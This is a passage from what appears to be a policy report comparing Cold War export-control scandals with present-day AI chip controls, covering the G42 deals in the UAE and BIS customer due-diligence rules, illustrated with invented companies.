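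Wicken attributes this partly to money, since Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy. But he also found that many European engineers and businessmen thought the COCOM rules existed to protect American industry. Toshiba Machine had some reason to think the rules hurt only the companies that followed them, because it had seen a French company win the order it had turned down.

### Punishing the parent company

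Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer for the cameras and demanded a ban on Toshiba's products. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) argued that U.S. penalties would make allies less willing to cooperate and that Japan and Norway were already repairing their export-control systems. One of the papers added that overly detailed standards would show exporters how to avoid them.

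Congress passed sanctions in August 1988. According to the U.S. Code, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary could not sell to the American government or export to the United States for three years. The parent companies were barred only from government sales, with exceptions. A separate law prohibited shops on military bases from selling Toshiba goods, except for microwave ovens made in America. The ban on the Norwegian subsidiary had little effect because Norway had closed the company the year before.

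Toshiba owned 50.8 percent of Toshiba Machine and said it had known nothing about the scheme. A report by Toshiba's lawyers found that the subsidiary's top management was involved but that Toshiba neither knew of the scheme nor took part. The report is detailed and damaging to the subsidiary, but Toshiba paid for it and had a $2.3 billion American business to protect.

In August 1987 the CIA told the White House that it had strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent company had been passing microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Tokyo also denied this allegation, which remains unproved. According to the CIA officer, officials pressed the agency to change its analysis, and one argued that it should report only what it could prove in court. Colin Powell, then a senior White House official, reportedly left a briefing unconvinced.

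That dispute has a modern counterpart. The Entity List, which BIS did not have in 1987, lets officials act on good evidence that falls short of what a prosecutor would need. It also leaves companies such as Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary, restricted over a risk that no court has examined.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

American politicians said that the sale had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its previous level, and that catching up would cost up to $30 billion. Later estimates of the damage range from $1 billion to $100 billion, so its size is very uncertain.

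A submarine's engines and pumps make noise, as do its hull pushing through the water and its propeller. Fast-turning propeller blades create bubbles that make a sound when they collapse, and each blade produces a regular beat as it cuts through the disturbed water behind the hull. Smooth, precisely curved blades reduce both kinds of propeller noise.

The timing casts doubt on the larger claims. The Soviet Victor III submarine entered service in 1978, five years before the first Toshiba machine arrived, and its quietness had already surprised the US Navy. The Navy secretary, John Lehman, mostly blamed the Walker family, American spies who had told Moscow how well the US could hear its submarines. Toshiba pointed to the French machines, which its engineers said they saw in the Soviet Union in 1983. A government source replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that the submarines went quiet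 "only after the Toshiba stuff went in", but American officials contradicted one another on this point.

Wicken separated three things the Soviets needed: a design for a quiet propeller, the ability to make one, and the capacity to make many. Soviet scientists had published important work on the design by the early 1970s. Norwegian and American experts thought Soviet workers could already finish a good propeller by hand, as American yards largely still did. But hand finishing was slow and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines, so automatic machines would let it re-equip them much sooner.

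The machines probably brought forward an improvement in Soviet propellers that was coming anyway. No Western investigator could say by how many years, because that depended on Soviet factories. This reading explains why the Navy could be right to worry. In 1984 its chief told Congress that listeners were finding the Victor III by low-frequency sound, including the beat of its propeller, the part of the noise that better blades would remove.

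### Machine tools for a Chinese airliner

McDonnell Douglas had a legitimate reason to send equipment to China because it was working with Chinese state companies to build airliners there. It was also closing a plant in Columbus, Ohio, that had made aircraft and missiles for the American military. In 1993 the state-owned China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC) agreed to buy surplus tools from the plant for $5 million. Some of the tools had made parts for the B-1 bomber, and 19 needed individual licences.

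Unlike Toshiba Machine, the company declared what the tools were. The Commerce Department knew the tools could be used to make military aircraft and reviewed the application at length before approving the export on 14 September 1994, according to *Export Controls* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The licences allowed CATIC to use the tools for civil aircraft at a named site, a machining centre in Beijing that CATIC never built.

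The tools left the United States between September 1994 and March 1995. Within months McDonnell Douglas learned that some had gone to a plant in Nanchang, hundreds of miles to the south, that made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles for the Chinese army. Commerce learned of the violation quickly, but its enforcement office took six months to open a formal investigation. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds* reports that by late 1995 Commerce had concluded that CATIC and two other Chinese firms "knowingly violated" the rules. By early 1996 the tools had moved to a civil aircraft plant in Shanghai with American approval, so the government regained some control over them.

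The case then moved slowly through the Justice Department. Attorney General Janet Reno did not approve indictments of McDonnell Douglas and CATIC until 1999, according to law enforcement sources cited by TIME. Boeing had bought McDonnell Douglas by then. In November 2001, Commerce closed a six-year investigation with a civil penalty of $2.12 million. This was the most the law permitted for the alleged violations, according to the Commerce Department's *McDonnell Douglas Fined for Violating Export Control Laws*.

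Commerce charged that the company's licence applications contained false statements about how CATIC would use the tools. If that was true, the company also knew that the Beijing centre was a fiction, or at least had reason to doubt the plan. The case ended by agreement, so the penalty order doesn't establish what the company knew. Commerce's own mistake is clearer, because it approved shipments to a building that did not exist. An official who visited the site before the tools left Ohio would have discovered this.

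GAO's 1995 audit, *Export Controls*, had already found that licensing and monitoring could not reliably keep sensitive exports to China from sensitive users, and officials at Commerce and State agreed. The audit made one exception, for satellite-related exports.

### Advice on a failed rocket

American companies built many of the world's communications satellites in the 1990s, and Chinese rockets launched some of them cheaply. American safeguards mainly protected the satellites, for example by keeping Chinese technicians away from them at the launch site. They were less effective at controlling conversations about the rockets.

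In January 1995 a Chinese Long March rocket exploded with a satellite built by Hughes. The company investigated and shared its findings with the Chinese side after a Commerce Department official cleared the release. In February 1996 another Long March crashed into a hillside, destroying a satellite made by Loral. Insurers wanted an outside review before they would cover the next launch. Loral led a committee of Western experts, including some from Hughes, which met Chinese engineers and questioned their explanation of the guidance failure. That May, Loral sent the Chinese a draft of the committee's report without the State Department licence that the US government said was required.

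The partners all wanted the next rocket to fly, and the arrangement involved no secret owner or false invoice. To satisfy the insurers, the reviewers had to tell the Chinese engineers where their reasoning was weak. Satellite launchers have much in common with rockets that carry warheads, so the same advice could have military value.

Loral disclosed the matter to the State Department within weeks. The public heard of it only in 1998, when newspapers reported a criminal investigation and Republicans in Congress noted that Loral's chairman was a large donor to the Democrats. The House set up a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox, a Republican. In its report, made public in May 1999, the committee unanimously concluded that both companies had deliberately acted without the licences they needed, and that China had learned things that could make its rockets and missiles more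 reliable.

Critics thought the Cox report claimed too much. Scholars at Stanford University accused it in a review that December of factual errors and inflammatory language, although they wrote mostly about its better-known chapters on nuclear weapons. On rockets, it is unclear how much advice about one fault in a commercial launcher would help with missiles of a different design. The committee had a stronger case on procedure, because Loral sent the advice before anyone in government could judge its value.

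Neither company faced criminal charges. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $14 million and spend another $6 million on compliance. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

Long before that, Congress had moved the licensing of commercial satellites back from the Commerce Department to the State Department, effective March 1999. Commerce had taken over licensing in 1996, a shift that GAO reviewed for Congress as the scandal grew. State treated satellites as munitions. A foreign satellite containing a single controlled American part then needed American permission to be launched, and American engineers needed approval for many technical discussions, even with allies.

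The change closed the gap that Loral had exposed, but it also made American manufacturers lose business. European companies designed satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. The American share of the market fell, but demand for satellites also slumped in the early 2000s, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the rules caused. In 2013 Congress let the President move satellites out of the munitions system. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce's control in 2014, but the ban on launching them from China remained.

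### What carries over to chips

| | Who concealed what | Time to detection | Penalty | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba and Kongsberg | The sellers hid the machines' capabilities from their own governments | Over four years from the contract to the letter to COCOM; 16 more months to the police raid | 2 million yen, suspended sentences and a one-year trade ban in Japan; three years of American sanctions | Heavier penalties and longer time limits in Japan and Norway |
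| McDonnell Douglas and CATIC | CATIC sent tools to an unapproved plant; Commerce charged the seller with false statements about their use | Months | $2.12 million, seven years after the sale | No major change |
| Loral and Hughes | No hidden party; Loral shared advice before asking for a licence | Weeks for officials, two years for the public | $20 million for Loral, $32 million for Hughes and Boeing | Satellites treated as munitions, 1999 to 2014 |

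A dismissed employee's letter exposed one case, a seller found its own tools in the wrong city in another, and in the third, Loral told the State Department what it had sent. Inspectors discovered none of the three. Megaspeed only partly fits this pattern, because BIS says its own monitoring picked up the first signs.

Governments also responded more to publicity than to evidence. Japan had American intelligence for about a year but sent in the police only after newspapers reported the sale. The Megaspeed listing, too, came only after a scandal.

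Delays in detection and punishment do more harm with AI chips than with machine tools. A milling machine can cut propellers for decades, so it is still a concern, and perhaps recoverable, if a government finds it after four years. Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips every year or two. A penalty that came seven years after the sale, as McDonnell Douglas's did, would arrive when the chips were obsolete and the buyer had already trained several generations of models on them.

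Toshiba Machine sold eight enormous machines and sent engineers to Leningrad to install them, so it always knew where they were. Megaspeed's chips are far more numerous, and a server fits in a van. Relabelling the product, as Toshiba Machine did, is harder with a finished Nvidia chip because anyone can look up its performance, but it is still possible with the unfinished dies that a foundry makes.

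Customers can now use an export-controlled product without receiving it. The Soviets could not make propellers remotely by renting time on a machine in Japan, but Orrin can rent time on Pellam's servers and download the results. An inspector who counted every chip in the building would not detect this, because none would be missing.

The way know-how is transferred has changed least. Kongsberg's staff trained Soviet operators in Leningrad, and Loral's engineers, like AMD's in Chengdu, passed on knowledge in the ordinary course of helping a partner. The CATIC tools could be moved to an approved plant, but the government could only fine Loral for the report it had faxed, because the knowledge could not be taken back.

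The biggest institutional difference is the loss of COCOM. Its purpose had become doubtful by 1991, when the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* described the Western allies as in an "ambiguous position" now that they had declared the Cold War over. They dissolved COCOM in March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and also keeps common lists, but no member can veto another's sale. Changes to the lists need every member's agreement, including Russia's.

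COCOM did not stop the export of the French presses, the hundred Norwegian control systems or the Toshiba machines. But because of COCOM, the sale to Leningrad was already illegal in both Japan and Norway, so the two governments could raid offices, charge people and close a company under their own laws. The United States had to persuade them to act, and could not have taken these steps itself.

With AI chips, the foreign direct product rule gives the United States the legal reach it lacked then, but often no partner government's law forbids the same sale. In 1986 the Americans had the evidence and couldn't get an ally to look at it, whereas in the Megaspeed case Singapore has asked Washington for more help.

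## Can conditions make a partnership with a doubtful partner safe?

In the Toshiba, McDonnell Douglas and Loral cases, governments reacted after the goods or advice had been transferred. By contrast, American officials were suspicious of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), from the start and negotiated conditions before it received advanced chips. The conditions were strict in 2024 but loosened quickly. Since July 2026 G42 has been free to buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, although that permission expires in April 2027.

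### What worried Washington

G42 builds data centres and sells AI services from Abu Dhabi. Its investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He also chairs the country's sovereign wealth fund, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, also published by Hindustan Times, describes him as controlling G42.

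It was therefore clear who made G42's decisions, but American officials were unsure who else benefited from them. Tahnoon's government post made this harder to settle, because an Emirati inspector looking for Chinese influence at G42 would be investigating the national security adviser's own company.

G42 had been building its data centres with Huawei equipment, and its investment arm held about $100 million of ByteDance shares, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). In 2023 the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether to trust Tahnoon with advanced American technology. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that American intelligence believed Beijing was using its relationship with G42 to gain access to American technology and AI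 research. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had past links to DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company that American investigators later connected to surveillance operations.

In early 2024 the chairman of the House China committee asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42. He cited its ties to an "expansive network" of firms that helped Beijing's security services or built surveillance tools, according to Politico's *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024).

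A more serious allegation became public in 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 gave Huawei technology which China used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Two of the newspaper's sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye. The sources were anonymous and the intelligence is not public. If the report is right, G42 passed on know-how, which no condition on American chips would have stopped.

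### What Microsoft and G42 agreed

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. Microsoft (2024) said a binding agreement gave the U.S. and UAE governments assurances about the deal.

The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is misleadingly named. Its parties are G42 and Microsoft, and the two governments were only consulted, according to the joint press release in wallstreet-online's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development*. The companies have not published the text. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the fullest account of its contents, based on public statements and press reports.

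According to Chavez, the agreement commits G42 to following American export law and provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. The American government is not a party, so Microsoft would presumably have to bring any claim, against a company in which it had just invested $1.5 billion. The government can still use export licences as leverage.

In July 2024 a congressional committee's spokesperson told Reuters that the UAE had blocked meetings between the committee's staff and G42. G42 referred questions to the Emirati government, according to *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*, WebJosh's repost of the Reuters story.

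### Divestment and the board seat

G42 promised in February 2024 to sell its stakes in Chinese companies. It later said it had removed about $150 million of Huawei equipment and had let Americans check its data centres and staff, according to NEWSru.co.il's summary of the Journal investigation. Selling the stakes addresses who benefits, because a part-owner of ByteDance profits when ByteDance does. A share sale is also fairly easy to verify. But an owner can sell to another fund under the same person's influence, and a sale does not end relationships between employees. Chavez adds that G42 took these steps voluntarily, not under its agreement with Microsoft, so it could probably reverse them without breaching the agreement.

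Some evidence suggests that G42's break with Huawei was incomplete. Commerce Department staff warned their superiors in 2025 that G42 used Huawei equipment and services and relied on systems that outsiders could have entered. They also noted that executives at other Emirati companies working with G42 had come from Chinese technology firms. These details come from Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Politico report. The two accounts could both be true if G42 had removed Huawei equipment from the data centres meant for American chips but still used it elsewhere, but nobody has published an inventory of G42's equipment.

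When intelligence contradicted G42's promises, Gannon hinted at the problem to the Emiratis so that they could fix it. This approach divided Washington, and critics thought it helped the government overlook continuing ties to China. A partner can also learn from such hints which of its contacts American intelligence can see.

As a director of G42, Smith receives its accounts and hears about large contracts before outsiders do, but he has only one vote and depends on managers to show him the right papers. Allen Wu kept running Arm China for almost two years against the wishes of its main shareholders, so a single director would have little chance of stopping a determined chairman. Smith's position is also awkward because Microsoft profits from G42's growth. He could resign in protest, which would at least warn the American government, but doing so would damage Microsoft's own investment.

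### Who runs the computers

In September 2024 the American government approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE. G42 owns the building, and Microsoft runs the cloud software on the servers inside it. Microsoft also considered what Chavez calls a "vault-within-a-vault", a locked, separately controlled area for the chips and AI model weights.

This is the best of the safeguards because it addresses who uses the chips without relying on G42's word. Orrin, the invented AI developer from an embargoed country, would need an account from Microsoft to get computing time there. However, the servers are in the UAE, in an Emirati company's building. Chavez warns that a host country's authority over the physical site may override American influence. An arbitrator in London could award money but could not physically recover a server. The arrangement also seems to cover only the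 systems that Microsoft operates, not G42's other projects.

Later Gulf deals differed in who would run the machines. The largest is Stargate UAE, a planned campus that G42 owns and OpenAI, Oracle and others are helping to build. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, the country's main AI company, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. Chavez compared the arrangements as they stood in October 2025.

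| Deal | Who owns the data centre | Who runs the computers | Security agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | Between the two companies, unpublished |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | American companies, as planned | A US–UAE framework with details unsettled |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Undisclosed | Amazon | None disclosed |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | None disclosed |

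In the last of these, Nvidia sells the chips and Humain does everything else. An outsider could learn from Humain's own announcements who owns and chairs it, and still know nothing about its customers.

### Screening customers and checking the records

Under its agreement with Microsoft, G42 must identify its customers and exclude Chinese ones. It also volunteered to check the parties it deals with against the US government's consolidated list of restricted parties. Screening should catch a Chinese company that applies under its own name, but it is much less likely to catch a reseller in a third country whose papers are in order. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), advises data centres not to rely on a customer's signed statement when other signs contradict it.

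Audits are meant to check whether the other promises are being kept. A joint committee of Microsoft and G42 is supposed to meet every quarter to review compliance, but both companies would lose business if it found a serious breach, and they have not published its findings. American licences for the Gulf were also expected to require usage logs and give American inspectors a right of entry.

In February 2026 G42 proposed a more ambitious, voluntary scheme with cryptographic tracking of chips and verification of users. Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, telling a House committee that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a shared view of its clusters that he said could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access. By April the State Department was more cautious, saying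 that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the tool. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the department also credited G42 with progress on its "already operational" Regulated Technology Environment, a secured setting for American chips.

Cryptographic tracking would improve on Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed, which left the number of chips in doubt. It could confirm that a chip is in the right building, but checks on users would still depend on what customers reveal about themselves. The State Department's praise is the closest thing to a public report on G42's compliance, but the U.S. government wanted the deal to succeed, and no independent auditor has published a finding.

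### How many chips, and how fast

Limiting the number of chips reduces the damage if other safeguards fail, though it reveals nothing about the partner. Under a preliminary agreement of May 2025, the UAE could have received up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Officials then hesitated for months over whether to sell directly to a company belonging to Tahnoon. In November 2025 they approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, for buyers in the UAE, according to ServerNews, a Russian trade site relaying a Datacenter Dynamics report.

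Even this smaller number would leave room for a hidden customer. BIS's November 2026 rule requires a licence for supplying Chinese companies at a TPP of 12 million. A GB300 chip has a TPP of 54,000, so 223 of them, less than one percent of 35,000, exceed that threshold. Limits also tend to erode through what Chavez describes as "drift", in which an operator with 100,000 licensed chips adds a few thousand more, then more power, then another building. Each step looks minor, and officials never review the resulting site.

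Staged licences give the partner a reason to comply with the terms on the current batch, because it wants the next one. They help a little with every kind of opacity, because officials can withhold the next batch until their questions are answered. Arm and AMD had similar leverage over their Chinese ventures for as long as those ventures needed the next design. The method depends on officials judging each stage by compliance, but in the Gulf they also considered investment. Commerce reportedly authorised the November sales only after pressing the UAE to make good on its investment pledges, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. The sales also came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", whose text is not public.

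Then the UAE joined the American war against Iran. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the country out of two groups it flags for weapons proliferation and into Country Group A:5, alongside close allies. The Federal Register notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), cites the war, trade and the quality of Emirati export controls as reasons. Advanced chips still need a licence in the UAE, with exceptions for government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American firms, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. BIS also "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed AI investment company.

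The rule therefore removed the limit on quantity and the staged licences for G42 at the same time, eight months after the first large approval. The first Nvidia shipments had arrived by May 2026, so officials had perhaps two months' experience of G42 running the chips. The EAR's rules on end uses and end users still apply, including the November limits on remote access for Chinese companies. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, also told critics that the company was keeping its regulated environment, with both physical and software controls (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*), though whether it does so is now largely up to Core42.

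Saudi Arabia has not received the same status. Humain announced in October 2026 that it would add about 27,000 Nvidia chips, but it still needs American approval for them, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). More than half of the new capacity is for an American customer that Humain did not name.

### "Become U.S. companies"

G42 and Core42 keep their approval only until 6 April 2027. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to BIS to renew it. The rule does not define the phrase, and export-control experts told EnterpriseAM they had never seen such a condition. The phrase could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to American investors, or putting sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board. Bloomberg reported that G42 has held exploratory talks about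 a majority sale. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it would comply with all applicable requirements.

These versions would have very different effects. Registration in Delaware would be a formal change that left Tahnoon in charge. An American majority would settle ownership, but the data centres would remain in Abu Dhabi and the investors might let the present managers run them. A separate American board with power over customers and access would do the most, because it would cover both decisions and use. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring. She told EnterpriseAM in *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) that the grey area would last "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk".

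### Money on the American side

Staged approval also requires a government with no private interest in approving. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal revealed that Tahnoon had secretly bought into World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family helped found. Four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, he and others had agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of the company. Trump later declared $263 million of income from the sale. MGX used World Liberty's digital currency for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. In September 2025 the New York Times had investigated the overlap between the Binance deal and the chip talks.

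The White House denies any conflict of interest and responded to the January report by saying that Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives. He called the July rule one of the administration's most significant achievements. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said at the same hearing that it smelled like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme".

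The published record does not show that the UAE got the chips because of the money. It had lobbied for them since the Biden years, that administration approved the first shipment, and the war gave Washington a separate reason to reward Abu Dhabi. But there is also evidence that the July decision was not based on a finding that G42 was safe. Career staff at Commerce had advised against loosening the controls, and five people told Politico that the administration ignored them (*Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asked Commerce for any risk analysis it had done and pointed out that the UAE is the only country in Group A:5 that belongs to none of the international export-control regimes.

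The stake was also opaque in a way that none of the safeguards addressed. When Commerce approved the first large sale to G42 in November 2025, the public did not know that the company's chairman was in business with the president's family. Even if no official acted on that tie, it makes the government's assurances about G42 harder to rely on, and those assurances are most of the available evidence.

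### Is the bargain a good one?

Supporters argue that the conditions changed G42's behaviour. It gave up holdings in China and a large amount of Huawei equipment, and it accepted checks that no American official could have imposed on a company buying Chinese chips. They say the UAE would have turned to Beijing if Washington had refused. Chavez, who criticises many details of the Gulf deals, agrees that leaving these markets to China would be worse than managing the risk of leakage.

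The threat to buy from China is easy to overstate. Huawei tried to sell the UAE its AI processors, but EnterpriseAM notes that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training models. G42 needed American suppliers more than they needed G42, which suggests Washington could have asked for more or kept the 2024 conditions longer.

Opponents doubt that the UAE can protect what it has received. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a great partner against Iran did not show that the country could "keep a data center secure". A more basic problem is the risk of physical attack. In March 2026, during the war, strikes hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals* argues that American companies could have built in more reliable allied countries. Chavez also worries that Gulf money, such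 as MGX's investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, may give the UAE and Saudi Arabia influence over American companies and policy.

There is no public evidence that a restricted chip has gone from G42 to China. That is somewhat reassuring, but few chips had arrived before mid-2026 and outsiders cannot check. The 2024 arrangement is easier to defend, because Microsoft ran the machines at a single site and the government could refuse the next shipment. Under the July rule, G42 can own and run the chips itself, and Washington has to trust it on most of the points that worried the CIA in 2023. BIS can still refuse to renew the approval in April 2027, but by then G42 will have had almost nine months to buy as many chips as Nvidia would sell it.

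## What must a supplier find out about its partner, and what happens when it does not?

The United States sent a CIA officer to Abu Dhabi before it let G42 have advanced chips. Governments give very few customers that much attention. Usually a server maker has to judge a new customer on its own in a few weeks, largely from documents the customer supplies, and it can face a penalty if it judges wrongly.

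### What counts as knowing

BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export even if the company acted in good faith. Under this strict liability standard, the agency has to show that the shipment needed a licence and did not have one. The maximum fine per violation is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which means knowing that the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. A convicted individual can face up to 20 years in prison.

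Strict liability matters less where the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows. Shipping an advanced AI chip to a Malaysian company requires a licence whatever the seller knows about the buyer. But section 744.24, the November 2026 control on remote access, applies only if the seller has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that supplies restricted companies above the TPP threshold.

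Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of "a high probability" that something is true or will happen, though the definition gives no percentage. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. According to a commentary on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, American anti-bribery law has used the same standard since 1988, including for bribes that companies pay through agents, and the EAR have contained it since 1996. A sales manager who works out who the real buyer probably is and then stops asking has knowledge under this definition, but vague unease about a customer is not enough.

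### Red flags

Under BIS's *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, a seller who sees nothing abnormal may generally rely on what the customer says. If information that reaches the seller raises a red flag, the seller must ask about the use, the user and the destination, then reassess all the information. It may ship if it finds an innocent explanation. Otherwise it should drop the sale or submit all it knows to BIS, normally in a licence application, and wait.

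Sellers cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant. A company must not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the goods' actual use, and BIS usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. BIS can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the company, even if that employee never told head office.

BIS's numbered list of red flags is not exhaustive. Some of the oldest describe implausible orders, such as a small bakery buying several sophisticated lasers, while newer ones deal with unclear partners. Red Flag 21 covers orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, particularly for goods such as advanced computing items, where a seller would normally know. Red Flag 24 covers new customers whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. After Zhipu AI was added to that list, it founded a subsidiary with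 some of the same leaders. A supplier that used to sell to Zhipu would probably have had to consider Red Flag 24 when the subsidiary placed an order.

The Affiliates Rule added Red Flag 29, which covers customers partly owned by listed companies. A seller who knows that a customer has a listed owner must find out how large the owner's stake is. A seller who cannot tell whether the stake is 20 or 60 percent, for example, needs whatever licence a sale to the owner would need, unless an exception applies. Even a known minority stake can be a red flag, according to BIS's notice of the rule in the Federal Register (2025).

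The suspension covers Red Flag 29, though Crowell & Moring advises continuing to follow it. The duty would have little purpose at present, because restrictions on a listed owner do not extend to legally separate companies that BIS has not listed.

The older duty to investigate suspicious circumstances still applies. A seller who learns that a listed company owns part of its customer has reason to ask whether the goods are for the owner. Red Flag 29 returns after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

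### The customer's customers

Under a note to section 744.24 that National Law Review quotes, an exporter selling advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre is now "expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's own checks on its customers. The data centre finds out who its customers are, including whether anyone in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The seller must then get the results, keep a record of them and be ready to show it to BIS. In explaining the rule, BIS wrote that it wanted to stop companies from avoiding it "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

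If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, the seller is presumed to have knowledge and must resolve the matter before it ships. Without this presumption, officials would have to show that knowledge from what the seller saw and did.

BIS had already used customer checks in its January 2026 rule on H200 chips. According to the Federal Register, Chinese recipients of licensed chips must screen their own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Every H200 sale to China goes through a licence application, so officials can look at the buyer first. Under section 744.24, by contrast, the seller first judges whether an application is necessary.

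The obligation may extend beyond two layers, because section 744.24 also covers customers from unrestricted countries who train models for a Chinese company. The seller would then need to know about the clients of its customer's customer, even though neither it nor the data centre has a contract with them. The note lists what sellers should ask about ownership and control, but how they should investigate work that a customer does for others is much less clear.

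Holland & Knight thinks the note extends "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership. If so, a seller may have to check who controls a data centre's customers more closely than who controls the data centre itself, because BIS's guidance on the headquarters test gives no criteria for control.

### A new customer with an empty office

Suppose that Lorne, an invented cloud company, orders 200 servers for $60 million from Dray, an invented American server maker. Each server has eight H100 chips. Lorne is in a country where such chips do not need a licence merely because of the destination. It offers to pay the full price in advance, with money from a lender it does not name. Dray's local representative visits Lorne's registered office and finds it vacant.

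| What Dray has learned | Is it a red flag? | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Lorne is seven months old | Yes, because BIS's list includes customers with little or no business background | Contracts for space and electricity; founders with a record in the industry |
| Its office is vacant | Probably, although the list does not mention empty offices | Staff who work at the data centre, which Dray can visit |
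| It has one director | Not by itself, but it would be if she were also a senior manager of a listed company | Her other posts, and who can dismiss her |
| It will prepay $60 million | Yes, if a sale like this would normally involve financing | Records showing where the money came from |
| It will not name its lender | Yes, because someone else may be the real purchaser | The lender's name and ultimate parent, and the loan agreement |

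None of this proves that Lorne is hiding a restricted company. Founders may rent a cheap registered address until the data centre opens, and buyers of scarce chips often pay deposits. But the supplier still needs an explanation for the lender, because Lorne is too new to have earned $60 million and BIS considers chips to be "for" a restricted company that buys them directly or indirectly.

Dray also needs Lorne's customer checks. The servers have a combined TPP of about 25.3 million, more than twice the threshold in section 744.24, so it matters who will rent them.

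If the lender is a local bank, the data centre exists, and the customers are hospitals and a university with known owners, Dray may ship without a licence. It should keep the evidence and must warn Lorne in writing that changing customers later may require BIS's permission.

The lender could instead be a finance company owned by Orrin, the AI developer from an embargoed country, and Orrin might plan to rent 150 of the servers. Dray would then need a licence, because Orrin would be the majority user and exceed the threshold. Dray could apply or give up the sale, but it could not ship while BIS was deciding.

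If Lorne gives full details of its customers but will not name the lender because the loan is confidential, the presumption of knowledge, which concerns the customer checks, does not apply. Dray still has an unexplained red flag, so it should refuse the order or submit the facts to BIS. If Lorne withholds the customer information as well, Dray is presumed to know that the data centre will exceed the threshold, and shipping without a licence would break section 744.24 unless Dray could resolve the doubt another way. A signed assurance from Lorne's director would not be enough, since a red flag obliges the seller to verify such statements.

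Dray's responsibilities continue after delivery. Suppose a year later a company in another country asks it to repair forty of the servers. BIS treats uncertainty about whether a machine had the required licence as a red flag, even when a customer asks only for maintenance. If Dray knows that someone moved the servers illegally, repairing them is itself a violation.

### Cadence and Applied Materials

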